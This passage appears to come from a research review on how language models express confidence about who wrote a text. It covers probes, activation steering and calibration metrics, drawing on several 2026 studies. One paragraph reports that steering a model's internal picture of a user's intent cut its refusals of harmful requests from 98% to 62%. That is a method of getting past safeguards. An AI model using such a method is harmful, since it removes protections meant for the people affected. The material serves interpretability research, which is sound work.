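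The size of the gap may be specific to these prompts and models. The likelihood method compares the unsigned text with one author at a time, while the direct question requires the model to read all ten samples together and report an ID. Direct answers also depended heavily on the model and, in Huang and colleagues' tests, on the prompt. Newer models may make better use of the information in a text when asked directly.

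The prompt also affects the likelihood method. On film reviews, accuracy with the base model was only 70% without the line announcing another text by the same author. With that line, adding instructions to focus on style made little difference. For all four Llama models that Hu and colleagues tested in both base and chat versions, the likelihood method was more accurate with the base version, by 3 to 16 percentage points. This fits the idea that assistant training makes a model's text probabilities less direct evidence of who wrote a text.

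These results concern only which author ranks first. Hu and colleagues didn't ask the model for percentages, read the token probabilities of the authors' IDs, or measure how well calibrated their posteriors were. If posteriors like the 99.8% in their worked example are typical, they are too extreme for a method that picked the wrong author in 15% of the film-review tests with the Llama 3 base model. Temperature scaling could make them less extreme without changing which author ranks first.

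### What may carry over to authors

Some of these findings concern how models produce numbers, so they probably apply to authorship questions too. Stated percentages may cluster on a few values, and they may rise or fall with the format of the question. ECE may also improve only because accuracy changed, without the model getting better at judging its own uncertainty.

The direction of the error is less likely to carry over from factual questions to authorship. Models are usually overconfident on factual questions, but Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident when it named authors without a list of candidates.

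Stated confidence in an author may be useful even if stated confidence on factual questions is poor. Cacioli's screening classed the stated confidence of seven leading models as invalid when they were simply prompted for a percentage. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 list and weigh the evidence first, and its stated confidence separated right names from wrong ones well. The prompts, models and tasks all differed, so we can't tell which of them explains the contrast.

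Agreement between repeated answers may also be a rough signal of a model's accuracy at identifying authors. It overstates accuracy when the model repeats the same mistake, as Fable 5.2 sometimes did on Reddit comments.

Factual questions also involve a different kind of uncertainty from authorship questions. On 84.6% of the trivia questions used for training, Gemma was right in either all ten runs or none, so two confidence levels could describe its success fairly well. Even someone who knows the work of critics A and B perfectly may find them equally likely to have written a given film review. The correct answer is then 50% for each, and training on trivia would provide few such examples.

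Training a model to state calibrated probabilities for authors would require texts with known authors, including many that several candidates could plausibly have written. Researchers would have to test the model on new authors and new kinds of writing to find out whether it had learned a general skill.

Hu and colleagues' setup, with ten candidates and one sample from each, would also suit a comparison of all the readouts. Researchers could give an open model the same texts and collect its stated percentages, the token probabilities of the ten candidate IDs, the names it gives in repeated runs and the likelihood posterior. They could then use the log score to find which distribution was most accurate. On texts where the readouts disagreed, they could check which of the other three the stated percentages matched most closely.

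## Evidence from inside the network

All the readouts in that comparison come from the text a model writes or from the probabilities it assigns to text it might write. Researchers can also look for a model's uncertainty in its activations, the numbers its layers compute.

### How to train a probe and steer an activation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations reveal how likely it is to name the right film critic. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand reviews by known critics. For each review, they record whether the model was right and save the activations at one layer and one position, such as the end of the prompt. These activations form a vector **h** of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

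score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that the scores match the right and wrong labels as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorize its examples. The researcher uses a separate set of reviews to choose the layer and the size of the penalty, then tests the probe on reviews that were not used for training or for these choices.

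If the probe does well, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. A poor result is harder to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance also depends on the number of examples and the share that carry any evidence. If only one review in 20 contained a clue to its author, a probe could miss a signal that the activations contain.

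A probe can recover information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, and the later layers use only the first. A probe could read the 4 perfectly, but changing it to 10 would have no effect on the output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes what may be a real example. Probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B recovered the gender of the name signed on a message, scoring 0.717 where chance was about 0.50, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs.

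Steering tests whether changing an activation changes the output. To steer confidence, a researcher subtracts the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, which gives a vector **v**. While the model generates a new answer, the researcher replaces the activation **h** with **h** + *α***v**, where *α* sets the strength and direction of the change. Random vectors of the same length serve as a control, because any large disturbance may change the answer. Even if **v** has a much larger effect than the random vectors, adding it may create activations that never occur with ordinary text, so the network may not normally produce its answers this way.

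### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their questions covered maths, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. To estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly, they had it try the question 50 times. In a separate prompt, they asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 and told it not to solve the problem.

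On new questions, the best probes for the base version of Qwen explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

A cosine near zero is normal for unrelated directions, since two random directions in a space with 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. Orthogonal directions can also give correlated readings, just as height and weight have separate axes on a graph but tend to rise together. Miao and Ungar therefore compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. Removing the ten accuracy directions left at least 96% of the probe's ability to predict stated confidence. The strongest correlation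 they found between readings from the two sets was 0.40, so Qwen's stated confidence was weakly connected to its chance of being right.

The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed one direction for high minus low confidence and another for high minus low accuracy. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a confidence and a solution. They attribute this reversal to reasoning that interferes with confidence. But their combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so something about the request must have caused the reversal. This could matter for authorship, where researchers usually ask for a name and a confidence together.

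Strong steering could lower Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 23%, or raise it to 99%. However, Miao and Ungar collected their examples of high and low confidence by adding notes to the prompt, including one that told the model to assume it was probably wrong. The resulting vector may therefore partly reflect the model following such notes rather than assessing its own ability.

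Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. They averaged the steered confidence over 50 runs. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on maths problems, in percentage points.

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
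| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, which doesn't match their figures. When steered, the model essentially writes out the probe's estimate as its confidence. The result shows that the activations contained a good estimate of accuracy and that steering could make the stated number follow it. It doesn't show that the model uses this estimate without steering. A user could get much the same benefit by reading the probe directly.

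### A distorted scale or missing information

Stated confidence can be informative even when it is poorly calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. They trained probes to predict whether each forecast would be correct, then compared one probe with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts.

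| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.758 |

Stated confidence was close to calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

The similar AUROCs mean that the model's stated confidence ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones about as often as the probe did. Someone who knew the past results could read a stated 0.93 as 0.70 and a stated 0.75 as 0.44, which would remove much of the calibration error without access to the network. The similar ranking therefore suggests a distorted scale more than missing information. It doesn't prove this, because the probe and the stated confidence might do well on different forecasts, in which case combining them would work better than using either alone.

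The comparison of ECEs also gives the probe an advantage, because training on past outcomes taught it which frequencies go with which activations, while the stated confidence had no such correction. In a separate test on maths, Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the stated confidence of one model, and its ECE was then slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). Some of their forecasting probes discriminated well but remained overconfident. The probe's scale comes partly from its own design and training, so we shouldn't conclude that the network contains the number 0.70 and misreports it as 0.93.

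For another model, GLM-4.5-Air, a distorted scale can't be the whole explanation. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the stated numbers could close that gap. The probe kept a clear advantage after the researchers excluded runs in which the model had already mentioned a probability while reasoning.

Some evidence also suggests that stated probabilities respond to the same information as the probe. Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the forecaster's prompt or inserted a misleading one 1,792 times. The stated probability and the probe's reading moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five points but changed the written reasoning no more than chance variation would. The probability and the probe's reading still moved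 in the same direction in 79% of those cases. This suggests that a stated probability about authorship could respond to a clue that the model's explanation never mentions.

A larger version of the forecaster stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first (rank correlation 0.90). When the researchers made it answer immediately, its token probabilities were spread over several plausible answers. Reasoning concentrated the probability on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of questions. If the same happens when a model is asked who wrote a text, a researcher who wants to see the alternatives should read the token probabilities both before and after the model reasons.

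### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it with a temperature. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

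All four models abstained more often when their stated confidence was lower. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability and the question's difficulty and content. But it poorly predicted which answers were right, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

The stated confidence was also badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. Isotonic regression, the order-preserving method used earlier on guesses about dating-site users, reduced the ECE. The text of the paper's supplement gives a range of 0.005 to 0.032 after this correction, but a table there gives 0.001 for GPT-4o.

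This improvement is much less useful than it sounds. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.546. If a confidence measure with these values is calibrated, its confidences for two randomly chosen questions will differ by only about 4 points on average. The rescaled confidence can therefore do little more than repeat GPT-4o's overall accuracy for every question. For the news forecaster, which was right about 37% of the time, the same calculation gives an average difference of about 24 points. Rescaling could make the forecaster's stated confidence useful because that confidence already tended to be higher for good forecasts than for bad ones.

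The causal evidence that Kumaran and colleagues claim in their title comes mainly from steering Gemma. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they steered it most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they steered it most strongly towards high confidence. They built the steering vector from cases where the token probability of the best answer was far above that of abstaining, and cases where the two were close, so its effect on abstention is not surprising. They didn't steer stated confidence, so the link between stated confidence and abstention is still only a correlation.

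Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in rescaled token probability. Adding either measure to the activations hardly improved a probe's prediction of the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are "lossy projections of a richer internal state", meaning that each reflects only some of the information in the activations.

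### Whether the two accounts conflict

This view is compatible with Miao and Ungar's orthogonal directions. Suppose a network's state for an unsigned review consists of two numbers, its resemblance to critic A's work and its resemblance to critic B's. The stated confidence depends on their sum, because the network has learned to state high confidence when a text resembles text it was trained on, while the chance of naming the right critic depends on their difference.

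| Review | Resemblance to A | Resemblance to B | Sum | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The model would state a higher confidence for the first review, even though B is a much safer answer for the second. The sum and the difference are projections of the same two numbers onto orthogonal directions, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and each loses information. A stated confidence can therefore reflect something real in the network and still be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

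The studies disagree about how much the activations reveal about accuracy. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted accuracy well, and they conclude that the information is present in models but missing from their reports. Kumaran and colleagues' best probe for correct answers in Gemma had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 they give for token probability. On those questions, there was no sign of a much better estimate in the activations.

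The tasks may explain the difference. A maths problem can look hard before anyone tries to solve it, whereas a question about an obscure prize gives little sign of whether the model remembers the winner correctly. Miao and Ungar also predicted an average over many attempts, while Kumaran and colleagues predicted whether one answer was right. We can't infer from either result how well a model's activations predict its accuracy in naming authors.

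### Probes for a user's traits

Research on how models represent the people they talk to comes closer to the question of who wrote a text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They used conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits. After each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at that sentence's last token.

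The probes were very accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that a simple classifier did almost as well using only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model.

| Trait | Chen and colleagues' probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The artificial conversations may have made the traits unusually obvious. In one published prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for a conversation that reflected the user's gender. The accuracy of the probes therefore doesn't show whether Llama inferred the user's traits or only represented the words.

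Steering gives better evidence. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the model's answer changed from suggesting direct flights to Hawaii to stating that there were none. They also trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate at predicting traits but better for steering, with success rates of 93% to 100%, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set.

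Chen and colleagues' dashboard showed users a percentage for each trait, presented as the model's confidence. These percentages came from probes trained on the assigned traits, not from the model's own statements. Each category had its own probe, so the percentages needn't add up to 100%.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a model fills in a Wikipedia-style infobox about a user. In one example, the user mentions lifting heavy weights, and the model must complete the gender field. The researchers then trace which neurons contributed to the answer. This links the internal evidence to a belief the model expresses, though the model gives a label rather than a probability.

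In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a full probability distribution for each of 13 user traits, including gender, income and intent. They gave three open models real conversations and asked multiple-choice questions about the user. They then read the token probabilities of the answer letters and averaged the results over different orderings of the options to reduce bias toward any particular letter.

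They then trained two small matrices to transfer this information between two copies of the model. One matrix takes the activations from a copy that has read the conversation and compresses them into 128 numbers. The other adds those numbers to the activations of a copy that has seen only the question. Training brings the second copy's answer probabilities closer to those the model gives after reading the conversation.

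The researchers could also steer the model by changing the 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing them towards another value of a trait changed 78% of the model's answers about that trait, compared with 21% for steering the full activations and 13% for random vectors. But steering with the 128 numbers also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. If steering towards author B had similar side effects, it could change the relative probabilities of authors A and C.

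Changing the model's representation of the user also changed its behaviour. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama's representation of a user's intent from hostile to harmless, its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Steering its representation of the user's gender had about as little effect as steering with a random vector. So the model used information related to its answers about intent in responding to these requests.

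Their results also show why a probe needs realistic training examples. In Llama, probes trained on prompts that began with explicit cues about the user had a macro-F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 when predicting the model's answers about users in real conversations. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, and a perfect score is 1. A probe for authors might fail in the same way if researchers trained it on prompts that named the critic and then used it on unsigned reviews.

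Holmov and colleagues didn't ask the model for written percentages or check its answers against users' real traits. The 128 numbers also don't provide an independent check on the answer probabilities, because the researchers trained them to reproduce those probabilities. The probes used to test what the numbers contained predicted only the model's most likely answer for each trait. A probe could predict that answer correctly whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

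### What a posterior over authors would require

Neither a confidence probe nor a trait probe alone provides a posterior over authors to compare with a stated answer such as "A 30%, B 60%, C 10%". A confidence probe estimates how likely one answer is to be right, so if it gives B 55%, it doesn't show how to divide the other 45% between A and C. A trait probe predicts a label, such as the writer's gender, which may fit all three critics or none.

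Training a probe directly on the three critics would produce a percentage for each, but what the percentages mean would depend on the training labels. If the labels are the true authors, the probe estimates what someone could infer from the activations, which may include clues to A that the model never uses. If the labels are the model's own answers, the probe learns to predict those answers, and its agreement with a stated percentage may only show that it has done so.

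Holmov and colleagues' method could be adapted to address this problem. A researcher would ask an open model which critic wrote each review, record the token probabilities of the three names, and find a direction in the activations that raises B's probability. The researcher would then steer the model along that direction in two runs, asking it for percentages in one and having it continue the review without naming an author in the other.

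If the stated probability of B rose and the continuation also became more like B's writing, the same internal information would probably be influencing both. The researcher could test whether the two agree in size by estimating the weight on B from the continuations, using the earlier method based on how often each critic opens with dialogue. Suppose steering raised the stated probability from 60% to 80% but the estimated weight only from 30% to 35%. The stated probability would then depend on information that also affects the continuation, but it would still be much higher than the weight the network gives to B when it continues the text.
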